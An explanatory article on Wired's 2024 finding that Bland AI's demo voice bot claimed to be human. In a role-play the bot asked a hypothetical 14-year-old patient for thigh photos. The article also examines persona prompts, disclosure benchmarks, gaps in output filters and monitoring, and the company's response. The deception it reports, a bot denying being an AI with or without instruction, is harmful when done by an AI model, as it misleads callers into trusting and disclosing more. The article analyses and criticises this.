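# Bland AI's calling bots that claimed to be human: the June 2024 Wired report and the dispute over AI disclosure

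## What did Wired report about Bland AI's calling bots?

Bland AI is a San Francisco company that sells voice agents, software that combines speech recognition, a language model and a synthetic voice to hold phone conversations. Businesses use these agents to answer customers and make sales calls. In June 2024, the technology magazine Wired reported that Bland's public demonstration bot would tell people it was human, and that it had done so while playing a medical office worker on a call to an imaginary 14-year-old patient. The article set off an argument about whether people should be told they are talking to an AI, either at the start of the call or when they ask.

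This account of Wired's tests is second-hand. It comes from outlets that retold the article in the days and weeks after it was published, and those outlets contradict each other on one important point.

### The company in mid-2024

Bland was about a year old when Wired tested its bot. Two engineers, Isaiah Granet and Sobhan Nejad, founded the company in 2023. According to Lazarus (2026), in *Voice AI startup Bland raises $50 million*, the idea came from the experience of Nejad's aunt, who went without treatment because she could not reach her insurer by phone. Granet gives a more complicated account in a podcast interview, Product Market Fit Show's *180 VCs rejected him*. The pair had entered Y Combinator, a programme that funds and coaches new startups, with software for appealing insurance denials. They dropped it about three quarters of the way through the programme, and Granet settled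 on phone calls after he tried to build a bot that would order his food. About 180 investors then turned them down in three weeks, most because they thought people would soon stop making phone calls.

Granet says that in 2023 the bot took about five seconds to reply, too slow to pass for conversation, and that the company cut the delay to 400 milliseconds. A video demonstrating the speed drew attention, and the first substantial funding round followed in January 2024. By the end of April, according to Granet, Bland was earning at a rate of $2 million a year.

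Many of the customers behind that figure were resellers, agencies and firms that put their own brand on Bland's technology. Granet says he dropped half the company's customers right after a funding round in June, because these buyers kept asking for things he did not want to build. So around the time of Wired's tests, the business that set up a Bland bot might not have been the one the bot was calling for.

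Bland announced that June round on August 28, 2024, two months after the Wired article. It put the round at $16 million and its total funding at $22 million. The company described the announcement as its emergence "from stealth", a startup term for working out of public view, although it had spent the spring trying hard to get people to call its bot. VentureBeat named the lender Better.com and the retailer Sears as early customers.

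### The billboard

In April 2024 Bland rented two billboards in San Francisco, one for $40,000 and the other for $20,000 a month. They carried a phone number and the question "Still hiring humans?" The billboards were useful mainly as the subject of a video. Granet told A Product Market Fit Show that his team filmed one from the street on an iPhone, added captions to make the video look like it came from TikTok, and paid influencers to spread it. The whole campaign cost about $400,000.

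In the video, a man dials the number and a bot answers, with the pauses and interruptions of an ordinary conversation. DNA India reproduced an April 24 X post of the video, and NDTV reported that the post had 3.7 million views. Granet says the video has had close to a billion views across all platforms, though this is his own count. He also says calls peaked at 70,000 a day.

In the video, the bot tells the caller that it is an "AI agent". DNA India and NDTV both noted this, and NDTV added that without the admission a listener could hardly have told the voice from a woman's. The advertisement that made Bland famous promoted how human the bot sounded, but it also disclosed that the bot was a machine, and its joke depended on viewers knowing this.

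It is less clear how human the bot sounded in a full-length call. Granet says he first thought Bland had delivered a "very real-sounding" call around October 2024, some months after reporters had begun to describe the voice as nearly indistinguishable from a person's. He had a newer and better product to sell when he said this, which may have given him a reason to play down the earlier version. Still, it is easier for a bot to sound human in a short clip edited for social media than in a long call with a suspicious customer.

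### The role-play with an imaginary patient

Wired tried Bland's public demo bot, Blandy. According to the New York Post's *A popular AI chatbot has been caught lying on robocalls* (2024), available in a mirror copy, the bot played an employee at a pediatric dermatology office, and Wired told the bot it was talking to a hypothetical 14-year-old named Jessica. The bot asked the patient to photograph her upper thigh, so that a doctor could look at some moles, and to upload the pictures to shared cloud storage. It also said it was human.

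The Post Millennial's *AI chatbot claims to be human on call with 14-year-old girl* reprints some of the bot's lines. The bot asked for three or four close-up pictures through Dropbox and admitted that the request "might feel a little awkward".

Jessica was a character in a scenario that journalists made up. No girl was on the call, and nobody took or sent any photographs. Every outlet that retold the role-play called the patient hypothetical or fictional somewhere in its text.

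### Did anyone tell the bot to lie?

A bot gives an instructed denial when it claims to be human because its prompt (the written instructions for a language model's role and behavior) includes an instruction to do so. It gives an uninstructed denial when it makes the claim without being told to. A business that gets an instructed denial has requested it, but an uninstructed denial could occur on the calls of a clinic or shop that never meant to deceive anyone.

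Retellings of Wired's article disagree about whether the bot was instructed to lie in the dermatology role-play. DNA India reports that it was and that it obeyed, then kept denying it was an AI in later tests without being prompted. The New York Post says the bot lied in the role-play "without even being instructed to," and The Post Millennial agrees.

Other outlets' reports don't settle the matter. GZERO Media (2024) wrote that Wired "manipulated" the bot into lying, including in the role-play, and that the bot "complied with instructions" in asking for the photographs, which fits DNA India's account better. VentureBeat mentioned only that users could program the bots to lie. NDTV opened by saying that the service could lie without instruction, but did not connect this to the dermatology call, so its version fits either account.

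DNA India's more detailed account, in which the bot first lied when told to and later lied without being told, is probably closer to what Wired wrote. A writer in a hurry could easily have left out the first stage, whereas the opposite mistake would require inventing a whole stage of testing. The Post Millennial's version is weak evidence for the Post's account, because its description of the bot's "dialects, vocal styles, and emotional tones" matches the Post's almost word for word, which suggests that it was working from the Post. But DNA India was also summarising Wired's article, and we can't establish what Wired wrote by counting summaries.

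DNA India, the Post and NDTV all report that the bot claimed at some point to be human without being instructed to, but they differ over when. If DNA India is right, the testers had asked the bot to tell "Jessica" the lie that became the most notorious part of the story, and the more troubling finding came in later tests that most of the coverage barely described.

Some cases fall between the two categories. A prompt that casts a bot as an office employee gives it a human role to play, even if the prompt never mentions lying.

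### What a handful of tests can establish

Wired's reporters got a bot that Bland itself had made available to the public to claim to be human and to stick to that claim in a medical setting, which is enough to show that this can happen. If a limit was supposed to prevent it, the limit did not work in those tests. The reporters do not seem to have needed technical skill. The Post wrote that the technology "can be easily programmed" to convince people they are speaking to a real person.

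The tests were not designed to measure how often this happens on real calls. NDTV mentions "several tests", but none of the retellings gives the exact number or how many times the bot admitted to being an AI. The testers chose the scenarios and were looking for a failure, which is reasonable in journalism but a poor way to estimate a rate. A demo may also run on different instructions from a bot that a bank or retailer has set up for its own customers.

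*Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025), a later study of romance scams, tested three general-purpose language models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude 3.7. The researchers prompted each model to keep up a human persona, with the name, job and manner of a made-up person. They then put five challenges to each model, such as "Are you a bot?", repeating each one twenty times in separate sessions. None of the 300 attempts produced an admission, so obeying such an instruction was not unique to Bland's bots.

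*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025), an audit of sixteen models whose weights anyone can download, provides the closest evidence on bots that nobody has told to lie. Under neutral instructions, more than 99% of the answers acknowledged that the speaker was an AI. When the prompt assigned a profession, such as neurosurgeon or financial adviser, the average fell to 36.2%. The questions were about the speaker's knowledge and expertise, so answers without an acknowledgement did not necessarily deny being an AI. Still, the drop makes the uninstructed denials that Wired reported look less like a fluke of one company's demo.

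Neither study used phone calls. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) comes closer to Bland's business. It tested whether AI systems reveal what they are when asked, using 42,000 voice test cases and 7,000 text ones. However, researchers wrote the questions. The rate of disclosure in real calls would also depend on how many people ask and on what each business put in its prompt.

Bland's platform provides detailed call transcripts, according to VentureBeat, so the company or its customers could make such a count by searching for callers who asked whether the bot was human and checking its replies. By June 2026 Bland was handling more than 3.5 million calls a week, according to Lazarus. If a bot falsely claimed to be human on one call in ten thousand, it would do so on more than 350 calls a week, but a reporter who tried the demo a few dozen times would most likely never see it.

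### How the story travelled

VentureBeat dates the Wired article June 28, 2024, and the New York Post published its version the same day. By July 2, outlets in India and New Zealand had covered the story. Most of these reports drew on the same few elements: the billboard, the role-play, a comment from Bland's head of growth and criticism from Jen Caltrider, a privacy researcher at the Mozilla Foundation.

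The headlines described Wired's tests less accurately than the articles did. The Post's headline described the chatbot as "caught lying on robocalls" and lying to "users". A robocall is an automated call, usually an unwanted one, to a member of the public, and none of the retellings describes Wired testing one. The people who heard the bot claim to be human were journalists who knew what it was. The Post Millennial's headline put the bot on a call with a 14-year-old girl and left out the word "hypothetical", which its article uses three times. Anyone who saw only that headline would have believed that a machine had asked a real child for photographs of herself.

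Other outlets generalized from the single demo. On July 1, NDTV ran the headline "An AI Chatbot Is Pretending To Be Human", which implied that the behavior was ongoing. A day later, a New Zealand trade publication carried B2B News' *Bland AI's chatbots raise alarms about the future of AI-human interaction* (2024), which described the bots as the latest development in a "concerning trend". GZERO Media took the episode as a sign that startups were releasing "incomplete or faulty products". That description fits a bot that denies being an AI without instruction much better than one that lies because its user asked it to. By late August, VentureBeat was introducing Bland as a "controversial" company whose agents "sometimes pretend to be human". The VentureBeat writer disclosed being married to Wired's global editorial director.

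Emily Dardaman, an AI researcher and consultant whom Wired interviewed, called the trend "human-washing". The word is modeled on "greenwashing" and means passing off AI as human. GZERO Media called it "newfangled", but business ethics scholars had already used it in a slightly different sense, for advertising that misleads the public about what robots can do by making them seem friendly and lifelike.

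Dardaman's own example was a different company, which she did not name. It had promised its customers "We're not AIs" while its marketing used a deepfake, an AI-made imitation, of its chief executive. The company itself made that false statement, in a campaign it had planned. VentureBeat later extended the term to cover a bot that denies being an AI when someone asks, and people came to apply it to Bland in that sense. The billboard video fits neither meaning, because the bot in it said it was an AI.

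## Why would a calling bot say it is human?

If someone on a call asks a Bland voice agent, "Are you a real person?", three models process the question in turn, according to Kravitz's *The Comprehensive Guide to AI Phone Calling*, a Bland blog post last updated on May 21, 2026. A transcription model converts the sound to text, a language model writes a reply, and a text-to-speech model converts the reply to speech in a human-sounding voice.

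If the bot denies being an AI, the denial comes from the language model. The bot's other two parts only convert between sound and text, and the voice will read out "Yes, I'm a real person" as smoothly as "No, I'm an AI." The language model produces words that fit the text it is given, without first looking up what it is. That text includes the question, the conversation so far and the instructions that Bland and its customer wrote before the call. The model's training determines what counts as a good fit.

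All of this has to happen quickly. Kravitz writes that Bland adds software to coordinate the three models and handle interruptions, and runs the models on its own machines. Bland AI now advertises replies in about 200 milliseconds, so a long pause no longer reveals that the speaker is a bot.

### Base prompt, task and pathway

Bland applies a base prompt to every call. According to a post by Kravitz, the company arrived at the wording after building hundreds of custom systems. The post doesn't quote the prompt, so readers can't tell whether the prompt mentions disclosure. Customers put their own instructions in a field called "task". The language model receives both sets of instructions as text, and the post doesn't explain which takes priority if they conflict.

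Bland encourages customers to create a persona for the agent in the task field. Bland AI's *Send Call*, a reference page for developers, suggests telling the agent that it is a named customer service agent at a named company. The page also lists background sounds for the call, including an office with faint typing and chatter. Bland says it offers these sounds because total silence between the agent's sentences is jarring, but they also suggest a person at a desk.

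A customer can replace the task with a conversational pathway, which works like a flowchart. Each box, or node, holds either a prompt or a fixed sentence, and labels on the lines between nodes set the conditions for moving on. Customers can also create global nodes, which the agent can jump to from anywhere in the conversation, and a global prompt that applies throughout.

A careful deployer could use a global node to catch "Are you a real person?" and answer it with a fixed sentence. The language model would then only have to recognize the question. Without that node, the model has to generate its own answer. Bland's sample prompt for handling stray questions tells the agent to answer as well as it can and then steer the conversation back to its goal. The prompt forbids making up facts about the appointment but has no rule about what the agent may say it is.

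### Claire from Dr. Smith's office

A prompt can leave open how a bot should answer when asked if it is human, as one of Bland AI's own examples does. The company's guide to writing prompts recommends including a goal, a sequence of steps for the call, background information and a sample dialogue. It ends with a prompt for appointment reminders that readers can copy. The guide is undated, but Kravitz's post still referred readers to it in May 2026. Nothing connects the reminder prompt to Wired's tests, so it is only an illustration.

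The background section, written in the agent's voice, begins "I am an AI assistant created by Healthcare Company". In the sample dialogue, the agent instead opens with "Hello, this is Claire calling from Dr. Smith's office." Claire moves a patient's appointment from Tuesday to Wednesday and says goodbye without mentioning that she is an AI, and the patient never asks.

Suppose a patient asks an agent running on this prompt whether it is human. If the model draws on the background section, it can truthfully answer that it is an AI assistant that makes reminder calls for the clinic. If it draws on the dialogue, it is Claire, who works in a doctor's office and talks like a receptionist, so the natural reply is "Yes, of course." It might also say "This is Claire from Dr. Smith's office," which is friendly but doesn't answer the question. The two parts of the prompt don't strictly contradict each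 other, since an AI can have a name, but the sample dialogue doesn't show what Claire should do when a patient asks.

The same agent might give different answers on different calls. Bland's *Send Call* page lists a setting, from 0 to 1, for how random the model's replies are. The default is 0.7.

The sample dialogue may strongly influence what the agent says. Bland's guide says the agent will pick up and recreate the sample's mannerisms. OpenAI's *Realtime Prompting Guide* (2026) similarly warns that its voice model follows sample phrases closely and performs worse when instructions conflict, though that model processes speech directly instead of passing text along a chain.

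For calls that employees used to make, Bland's guide also advises customers to copy the employees' training guide into the prompt. This is a sensible way to get the details of the job right. But a training guide for human staff has no need to cover how to answer someone who asks whether you are human, and it may well include an instruction to introduce yourself by name. A customer who pastes it in could create a human persona without deciding to deceive anyone.

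### Denial on instruction

A calling bot can claim to be human without malfunctioning if a customer instructs it to. Bland's customers pay for an agent that uses the name they choose, asks the questions they list and stays on the subject. "Say you are human" is another such instruction, and the model will usually follow it unless its developer has trained it to make an exception.

In 2026 experiments, this exception was weak or missing. *Disclosure By Design* tested six text systems with prompts that gave them a human identity and told them not to say they were AI under any circumstances. Each disclosed that it was AI less than 1.5% of the time. *RealityTest* (2026), a larger benchmark also from the UK's AI Security Institute, took the models that had disclosed most often in its main test and added the instruction "Never say you are AI." Their disclosure rates dropped to between 3% and 27%.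 The rate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% with no role or instruction to under 5%.

A model told to hide that it is an AI could dodge the question without claiming to be human. On Bland's platform, though, there may be little difference between telling it to hide this and telling it to claim to be human. The *Send Call* page advises customers to pair any instruction not to do something with an example of what to do instead. A customer who wrote "don't say you're an AI" and followed this advice would need to supply another answer, and the obvious one is a false claim to be human.

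### Denial without instruction

It is harder to explain why a bot would claim to be human without being told to. The most likely explanation starts with how language models are trained. Developers first train them on an enormous amount of text, most of it by and about people. In that text, someone who gives a first name and a workplace is nearly always human, so the likely answer to "Are you human?" is "yes". Developers then train the model further to act as an AI assistant, and with a neutral prompt it readily says it is an AI. A human persona makes the conversation look less like one with an AI assistant and more like the human conversations in the original text, so the model becomes more likely to say it is human.

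This is reasoning from how the models are built, and none of the experiments here tests it directly. A small result in *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) fits it. When researchers asked a model whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 attempts, using stock phrases about being an AI language model. When they asked it to write a diary entry as itself, it described a human life in 24 of 25 attempts, with walks by a river and birdsong in the morning. The model seemed to have learned to call itself an AI when asked certain kinds of question, and to fall back on human material when the request took another form.

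We have much better evidence that personas suppress disclosure than evidence of why they do. *Disclosure By Design* gave models a prompt as simple as "You are a female called Jane who is 20 years old", with no instruction to hide anything. In most of the text models, disclosure fell from almost 100% to under 50%.

*RealityTest* used prompts closer to the ones Bland's customers write. One cast the model as a bank's customer service representative, midway through a call about a charge the customer didn't recognize. None of the prompts in the main test mentioned AI identity. To get realistic questions, the researchers described ambiguous conversations to 784 people in 49 countries and asked what they would say to find out whether they were talking to an AI. They put the most direct of these questions to 17 text models and six speech models.

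The text models disclosed that they were AI between 8% and 92% of the time, and the speech models between 10% and 57%. OpenAI's GPT-4o, released a month before the Wired article, disclosed 13% of the time in text, and its later GPT-5.1 did so 86% of the time. But newer models weren't reliably better across the industry, since all of Google's had among the lowest rates. The text results are probably the better guide to a system like Bland's, whose language model receives a transcript. However, the researchers didn't test Bland's own models.

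The benchmark's headline figures include evasive answers as failures to disclose, so they overstate how often models lie. In the paper's breakdown, 35% of all responses were explicit claims to be human and about 20% were ambiguous. Outright denials were clearly common, but 35% isn't a reliable estimate of how often models deny being AI without being told to, because some of those responses may come from runs in which the researchers told models to hide that they were AI.

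The wording of the question affected the results more than the choice of model. In text, wording accounted for 26% of the variation and the model for 18%. In speech, the figures were 37% and 10%. So a deployer who asks "Are you an AI?" a few times before launch and gets honest answers has learned little about how the agent will respond when a customer phrases the question differently.

How often a model discloses that it is an AI also varies with the job in its persona. For *AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, Alex Diep of Google asked models how they had acquired their knowledge. Those playing financial advisers acknowledged being AI in 35.4% of first answers, and those playing neurosurgeons in only 3.8%. Some of the neurosurgeon personas described medical school and years of surgery. The neurosurgeon prompt also specified renown and 25 years of experience, so a more detailed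 human biography may explain part of the gap. Larger models weren't consistently more likely to disclose than smaller ones.

### A call in Brisbane

In May 2026 a voice agent calling itself "Daniel" phoned an ABC Radio host in Brisbane shortly before a live broadcast and tried to talk to her about property sales. According to the ADM+S Centre's *AI cold-calling “real estate assistant” raises issues of consent, trust and transparency* (2026), she took several minutes to realize she wasn't speaking to a person. The agent didn't say at the start that it was an AI or that it was recording the call.

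Jean Burgess, a professor at Queensland University of Technology who studies the social effects of AI, told the centre that Daniel probably ran on a standard language model with a prompt. Such prompts can include instructions to stay in role and keep returning to the sale, she said, much as call centres tell workers to stick to the script. She hadn't seen the prompt, so this was an informed guess. The centre's report doesn't name the company behind the technology, and nothing links the call to Bland.

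The report also does not describe Daniel claiming to be human. A human name, a realistic voice and a sales script were enough to mislead a professional interviewer for several minutes. A rule that only banned bots from lying when asked would not have helped her until she thought to ask.

### Where a guardrail could sit

A company could use the model's training, the base prompt, a fixed opening line or a check on the agent's output to prevent its bot from denying that it is an AI.

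Training would be the most far-reaching fix, because its effects stay with the model wherever it is deployed. A developer could teach a model that a deployer may change its name, manner and job, but not its answer to a sincere question about whether it is an AI. *Disclosure By Design* suggests rewarding honest answers about identity during training, and including prompts that try to suppress those answers. If it worked, such training would prevent both kinds of denial, even on calls made for a deployer who wanted to deceive people. In spring 2026, the models tested in *RealityTest* did not yet disclose reliably. Even Claude Haiku 4.5, which had the top score of 92%, disclosed less than half the time on some phrasings of the question. Bland runs its own language models, so it is better placed to do this training than a company that rents one.

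Model makers can also give their business customers rules or advice, but these only help if the customers follow them. OpenAI's voice guide suggests a prompt outline with headings for role, tone, tools and safety, among others, but none for disclosure. However, the guide is about getting good results and doesn't set out what OpenAI allows its customers to do.

Adding a line to the base prompt is much cheaper than training and would cover every customer at once. It would help most with deployers who never thought about disclosure. In a separate experiment, Diep added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" to the neurosurgeon prompt, and disclosure rose from 22.7% to 66.6%. The line has to be specific, since disclosure was only 26.2% with "Always prioritize honesty". Even with the specific line, the models did not acknowledge being AI in a third of answers, and one model disclosed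 eight percentage points less often than without it.

A base prompt is much less effective when the deployer wants the bot to lie. *Disclosure By Design* tested placing "Always disclose you are AI when asked" ahead of prompts that ordered the model to hide that it was AI, and the disclosure rate stayed below 25%.

A fixed opening line doesn't depend on the language model. Bland's customers can set the agent's first sentence word for word, and if that sentence says the caller is an AI, everyone listening will hear it. This protects the many people who would never ask. Only 31% of the responses that *RealityTest* collected asked directly whether the speaker was an AI or a human, even though the instructions were to find out. Others asked "Are you married?" or requested a video call, and 37% didn't probe the speaker's identity at all. Such an opening line would have told the radio host in Brisbane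 that Daniel was an AI before the sales pitch began.

If a bot discloses that it is an AI only in its opening line, people can miss the disclosure or hand the phone to someone who didn't hear it, and the model can still give a false answer later in the call. Bland's customers also write the opening line themselves, so they can leave out the disclosure and have the bot introduce itself as "Claire."

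The last option is to check what the agent says during the call. Bland AI's *Guard Rails* describes a built-in check for whether the agent has disclosed that it is an AI, by default within the first 30 seconds. If it hasn't, the system can end the call, transfer it or move the agent to another step. This would catch a missing disclosure, but not an agent that disclosed after ten seconds and claimed to be human after three minutes. To catch the later claim, a customer would need to write a custom rule, which requires an enterprise plan.

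The built-in check is also off by default for new agents. If a customer turns it on without choosing an action, the system records the violation and the call continues. Strictly, a guardrail limits the model whatever its user asks, so a check that the customer can leave off doesn't qualify. Bland itself describes these tools as monitoring.

The output filters discussed in *Disclosure By Design* would be stricter, since they can block or rewrite a reply before anyone hears it. They can still miss a denial in unusual wording. A filter that looks for "I am human" might let through "I've been on the front desk since eight this morning." Waiting to filter a full sentence would also bring back some of the delay that Bland has worked to remove, since it advertises a voice that starts speaking while the language model is still writing. Without that wait, the person on the line could hear "Yes, I'm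 a real" before the filter had a complete sentence to check.

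## How did Bland AI answer its critics, and does the answer hold?

Michael Burke, Bland's head of growth, replied to Wired for the company. According to VentureBeat, Burke said the platform was for businesses working in controlled settings, not for personal or emotional conversations. He also said Bland monitored and audited its system to prevent unethical uses. "We are making sure nothing unethical is happening," he told Wired.

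### The case for Bland

Burke's short reply can support a reasonable argument. Someone who phones a lender about a mortgage has no relationship with whoever answers, and will judge the call by whether the application gets dealt with. An AI companion that claimed to be human would be deceiving its user about the relationship itself, which seems much worse.

Businesses are also easier to hold accountable than anonymous scammers. They have a name, an account with Bland and a reputation to lose, and their calls leave transcripts, whereas a fraudster who runs a downloaded model on a private machine leaves nothing for a platform to audit. *RealityTest* makes a similar distinction among people's reports of being unsure whether they were talking to an AI. It puts customer service in a group where the business and the caller mostly want the same thing and the stakes are low to moderate, and it puts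 scams in another.

A business can defend using a persona, too. *Disclosure By Design* distinguishes the role a system may play from what the system is. On this view, a bot can truthfully answer "yes" to "Are you a maths tutor?" and can go by a woman's name, but it can't answer "yes" to "Are you a human?" Bland's customers could therefore keep the persona of Claire from Dr. Smith's office, as long as the bot says it is an AI when a patient asks. Neither the arguments for personas nor the published accounts of Burke's reply show that any business needs its bot to claim to be human.

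### Caltrider's objection

Jen Caltrider, the Mozilla privacy researcher, told Wired it was "absolutely not ethical" for a chatbot to mislead people into thinking it was human. Her reason, as quoted by NDTV, was that "people are more likely to relax around a real human." A relaxed person may share things, such as photographs of their thigh, that they would otherwise keep private.

Some experimental evidence supports this. In *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design*, Xu, Dai and Yan (2025) worked with a truck-sharing platform whose voice bot phoned drivers to offer them jobs. Drivers became more likely to share information with the bot when the researchers added interjections and filler words to its speech. The experiment tested a humanlike way of speaking, not a false claim to be human, but such a claim would presumably also make people more likely to share information.

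Her objection also weakens Burke's distinction between business calls and emotional ones. People who answer the phone often don't know that they are talking to software, whereas people who open a companion app know from the start. *RealityTest* surveyed 503 people in the UK, and 62.6% said they had at some point been unsure whether they were dealing with a human or an AI. About nine in ten of the experiences they described involved customer service. So the setting Burke offered as reassurance is the one where people are most often unsure and where a false answer is most likely to be believed.

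Business calls can also be sensitive. The bot in Wired's role-play worked for a dermatology office, and when Bland announced its funding round that August, it listed healthcare and financial services among the industries it wanted to serve. In the same announcement, a partner at the firm leading the round praised Bland's agents because they "understand human emotion". He was speaking for himself, but his praise is hard to reconcile with a defence that relies on the calls not being emotional.

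Caltrider's remedy has limits, because people can be manipulated by a machine even when they know it is one. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) had about 2,000 people choose an e-book, some of them with the help of an AI shopping agent. The researchers had secretly marked a fifth of the books as sponsored. When the agent was free to promote those books in any way, 61.2% of people picked one, and labelling the books as sponsored did little to reduce the effect. The experiment didn't vary whether people knew the agent was an AI, so it isn't evidence against disclosure, but it suggests that a bot that truthfully says it is an AI could still talk people into things.

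### What would an auditor look for?

Monitoring works well when a customer misuses the platform, for example by dialing thousands of strangers. It is less likely to catch a bot that denies being an AI because a customer told it to. An auditor reading the transcript would see a bot following instructions, unless a rule prohibited the lie. In July 2024, B2B News reported that Bland's terms of service did not explicitly prohibit bots from posing as humans. If that was right, Burke was promising to catch unethical behavior while the company's published rules left out the behavior Wired had asked about.

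Bland has since given more detail about what it monitors. In *How Bland AI Ensures TCPA & DNC Compliance*, a company blog post updated in May 2026, Gujanicic mentions suspicious patterns, rapid high-volume dialing and other activity that could indicate misuse. Bland investigates these and may suspend the account. But if a clinic's bot made forty calls a day and told every patient who asked that it was a human receptionist, its dialing would look normal. "Misuse" is broad enough to cover the clinic, but the post never mentions bots that claim to be human.

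Bland AI has the records it would need to look for violations of its terms. Its *Privacy Policy*, updated in June 2026, lists call recordings and transcripts among the information the company collects, and monitoring compliance with its terms among the uses of that information. The company also stores transcripts of conversations with the demo bot on its website.

Even a good audit comes after the call. Bland AI's *50 TCPA Best Practices Checklist to Stay Compliant in 2026* warns customers that if a faulty consent setting has already affected 50,000 calls, "the damage is done before any audit runs". (The TCPA, or Telephone Consumer Protection Act, is the main US federal law on automated calls.) The same is true of a prompt that makes a bot claim to be human. Bland's built-in disclosure check does run during the call, but customers who want the bot to lie have no reason to switch it on.

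Burke's answer is a reasonable response to fraudsters abusing the platform, but it only weakly addresses what Wired had found. Bland could have met the criticism by promising to refuse instructions to claim to be human, or by enforcing a rule against them.

### Who is responsible for the lie?

Bland puts most of the responsibility on the business that uses the bot for its calls. "Ultimate responsibility for compliance rests with you, the user," Gujanicic writes of the rules on consent and do-not-call lists.

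That answer is partly fair when a customer has instructed the bot to deny being an AI. A clinic that tells its bot to say it is human has decided to deceive its patients, and it can't blame its software supplier. But the supplier is also at fault if it can read the instruction and carries it out anyway.

A deployer is harder to blame when its bot denies being an AI without being instructed to, because the deployer may not know it is happening. Twilio's *Your customers don't hate AI — they hate you lying about it* reports a survey in which 81% of brands said their AI agents disclosed what they were, while only 22% of consumers said they had experienced this. Twilio sells a tool for checking what agents say, so it benefits from reporting a large gap. Some consumers may also have missed or forgotten a disclosure, or dealt with companies outside the survey. Still, a gap that large is a reason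 not to rely on a deployer's own account of what its bot tells people.

In many voice products, one company trains the language model, a second builds the calling platform and a third makes the calls, so each can blame the others. Bland AI is less able to do this because it is close to being both model maker and platform. It writes the base prompt that governs every call, and it says in its account of its own history that it chose to build "the whole stack" because wrappers around other companies' models would never be good enough for large businesses. On Wired's test calls it was arguably the deployer as well, since the bot was its own public demo, though the testers supplied the role-play.

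Other platforms have taken more responsibility for disclosure, at least in their written terms. Talkdesk's *Acceptable Use Policy* requires customers to tell people clearly, no later than the first interaction, that they are dealing with an AI. AI Front Desk, which sells AI receptionists, plays disclosure messages on outbound calls and forbids customers to disable or alter them, except where its account settings and the law allow it. It still makes customers solely responsible for the disclosures the law requires. A contract term can't by itself stop a bot from lying, and the exception for account settings could be large. But both companies tell customers that concealment breaks the rules, which gives an auditor a rule to enforce.

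*Disclosure By Design* argues for building disclosure into the model itself, because deployers can leave out a notice and regulators may find no central platform to inspect. That reasoning is strongest for models that anyone can download. Bland has a central platform, so it can do more about both kinds of denial than a clinic can.

### What does honesty cost?

A business might want its bot to pass as human because it expects to sell more that way. The best-known evidence is *Machines vs. Humans*, a field experiment that Xueming Luo and colleagues published in 2019. They randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers to a highly structured sales call from a bot or a human worker.

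When the bot didn't reveal that it was a bot, it sold as well as proficient staff and about four times as well as inexperienced ones. When customers were told before the conversation, purchases fell by more than 79.7%, to roughly the level of the inexperienced staff. Customers who knew were also curt, had shorter calls, and rated the bot as less knowledgeable and less empathetic, even though its competence hadn't changed.

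This is the best evidence for Caltrider's claim that people behave differently with a human, but it also gives businesses a strong reason to ignore her.

The 80% figure is old, though, and it comes from one experiment on one kind of call. Xu and colleagues found a much smaller penalty when they randomly assigned 11,000 truck drivers to receive calls from the platform's bot. Disclosure at the start of the call reduced the chance of a response by around 11%. The two numbers measure different things, since responding to a dispatcher is a smaller step than buying something, and a driver who wants work has a reason to stay on the line whoever is calling. The journal's reference number for the paper dates from 2022, so the calls were probably made before today's language-model agents existed.

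Their results on speech style may matter more to a company like Bland. Interjections and filler words raised the chance of a response by over 5.6% and drivers' stated willingness to accept a job by over 10.1%. Outcomes still improved when the bot both used this style and disclosed that it was a bot, as the one in Bland's billboard video did. A business may therefore be able to offset some of the negative effect of disclosure by making the bot more pleasant to talk to.

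More recent figures suggest that people still treat machines differently, but they don't isolate the effect of disclosure. Willing (2025), in *Why AI Disclosure Could Make or Break Customer Trust*, reports that callers abandon about 4% of calls with human agents and nearly 25% of calls with disclosed AI. The figures come from Answering Service Care, which answers phones for other businesses and has an interest in the result. They also don't include callers who got an AI and weren't told, so we can't know how many people hung up because of the disclosure and how many because the AI was no help.

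Choi, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *How Good is AI at Twisting Arms?*, show why that third group matters. They studied calls to borrowers who had missed a payment and found AI callers substantially less effective than human ones. Bringing in humans six days after the missed payment closed much of the gap, but a year later, borrowers whom an AI had called first had still repaid 1% less of the original sum. The study compared AI callers with human ones but did not test disclosure, so a bot can do worse than a person for reasons unrelated to saying that it is a bot.

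*Justification for AI Use*, a trial that Grabe and Lübke registered in November 2025, comes closer to Bland's business. Grabe and Lübke planned to have a language-model agent phone 8,000 customers of a large technology company to arrange appointments. Half would hear the agent give its name and the purpose of the call. The other half would also hear why an AI was calling, for example because it could offer an earlier appointment. The registration lists no results and doesn't make clear whether the first group would learn that the caller was an AI. If they wouldn't, the trial would be testing disclosure and justification together.

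The penalty for disclosure probably persists and varies a great deal with the call, but the 80% figure can't be assumed to hold in 2026. Luo and colleagues found that the penalty was smaller among customers who had used AI before, and far more people have used it now. AI also now saves companies enough money to make up for some lost sales. In *Selling in the Wild* (2026), a study of an AI sales agent on shopping sites, the agent did about as well as human staff at 1.8% of their cost per conversation.

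These experiments also test an announcement at the start of the call, whereas the Wired story concerned what a bot says when someone asks whether it is human. If a bot has to be honest only when asked, its honesty would lose sales only on the calls where someone asks. If one person in ten asks, and all of them hang up at the answer, the business loses about a tenth of its sales, which is a weak commercial excuse for lying to them.

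### What Bland has said and done since

Bland's current advice to customers is closer to Caltrider's position than Burke's reply was. Its checklist lists procedural errors that AI calling systems make, including failure to disclose that the caller is an AI before asking for or confirming consent. The checklist also includes testing whether customers' agents deliver the disclosure, before and after launch.

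Bland AI also acknowledges that mandatory disclosure scripts lower conversion when a bot is confirming consent, "creating pressure to bury or delay the disclosure". Luo and colleagues had recommended delaying disclosure, since telling customers later in the call reduced the loss of sales. Bland AI lists that practice as a way to get into legal trouble.

The checklist, however, is a marketing post, not a company policy. Nobody seems to have edited it closely, since one of its fifty items still has a bracketed note marking it as a duplicate that needs replacing. It also gives no figures for the drop in conversion.

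Another post, Gujanicic's *Why Bland Can't Be Used for AI Outbound Cold Calling Campaigns*, sets a firmer limit. It bars customers from using the platform to cold-call people, because US law requires consent before an artificial voice phones them. The rule doesn't restrict what a bot may say about itself, so under it a bot could still claim to be human when phoning someone who had agreed to the call.

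These posts give legal reasons, such as damages of up to $1,500 per call, and don't mention the Wired report. They aren't evidence that the 2024 criticism changed anything at Bland.

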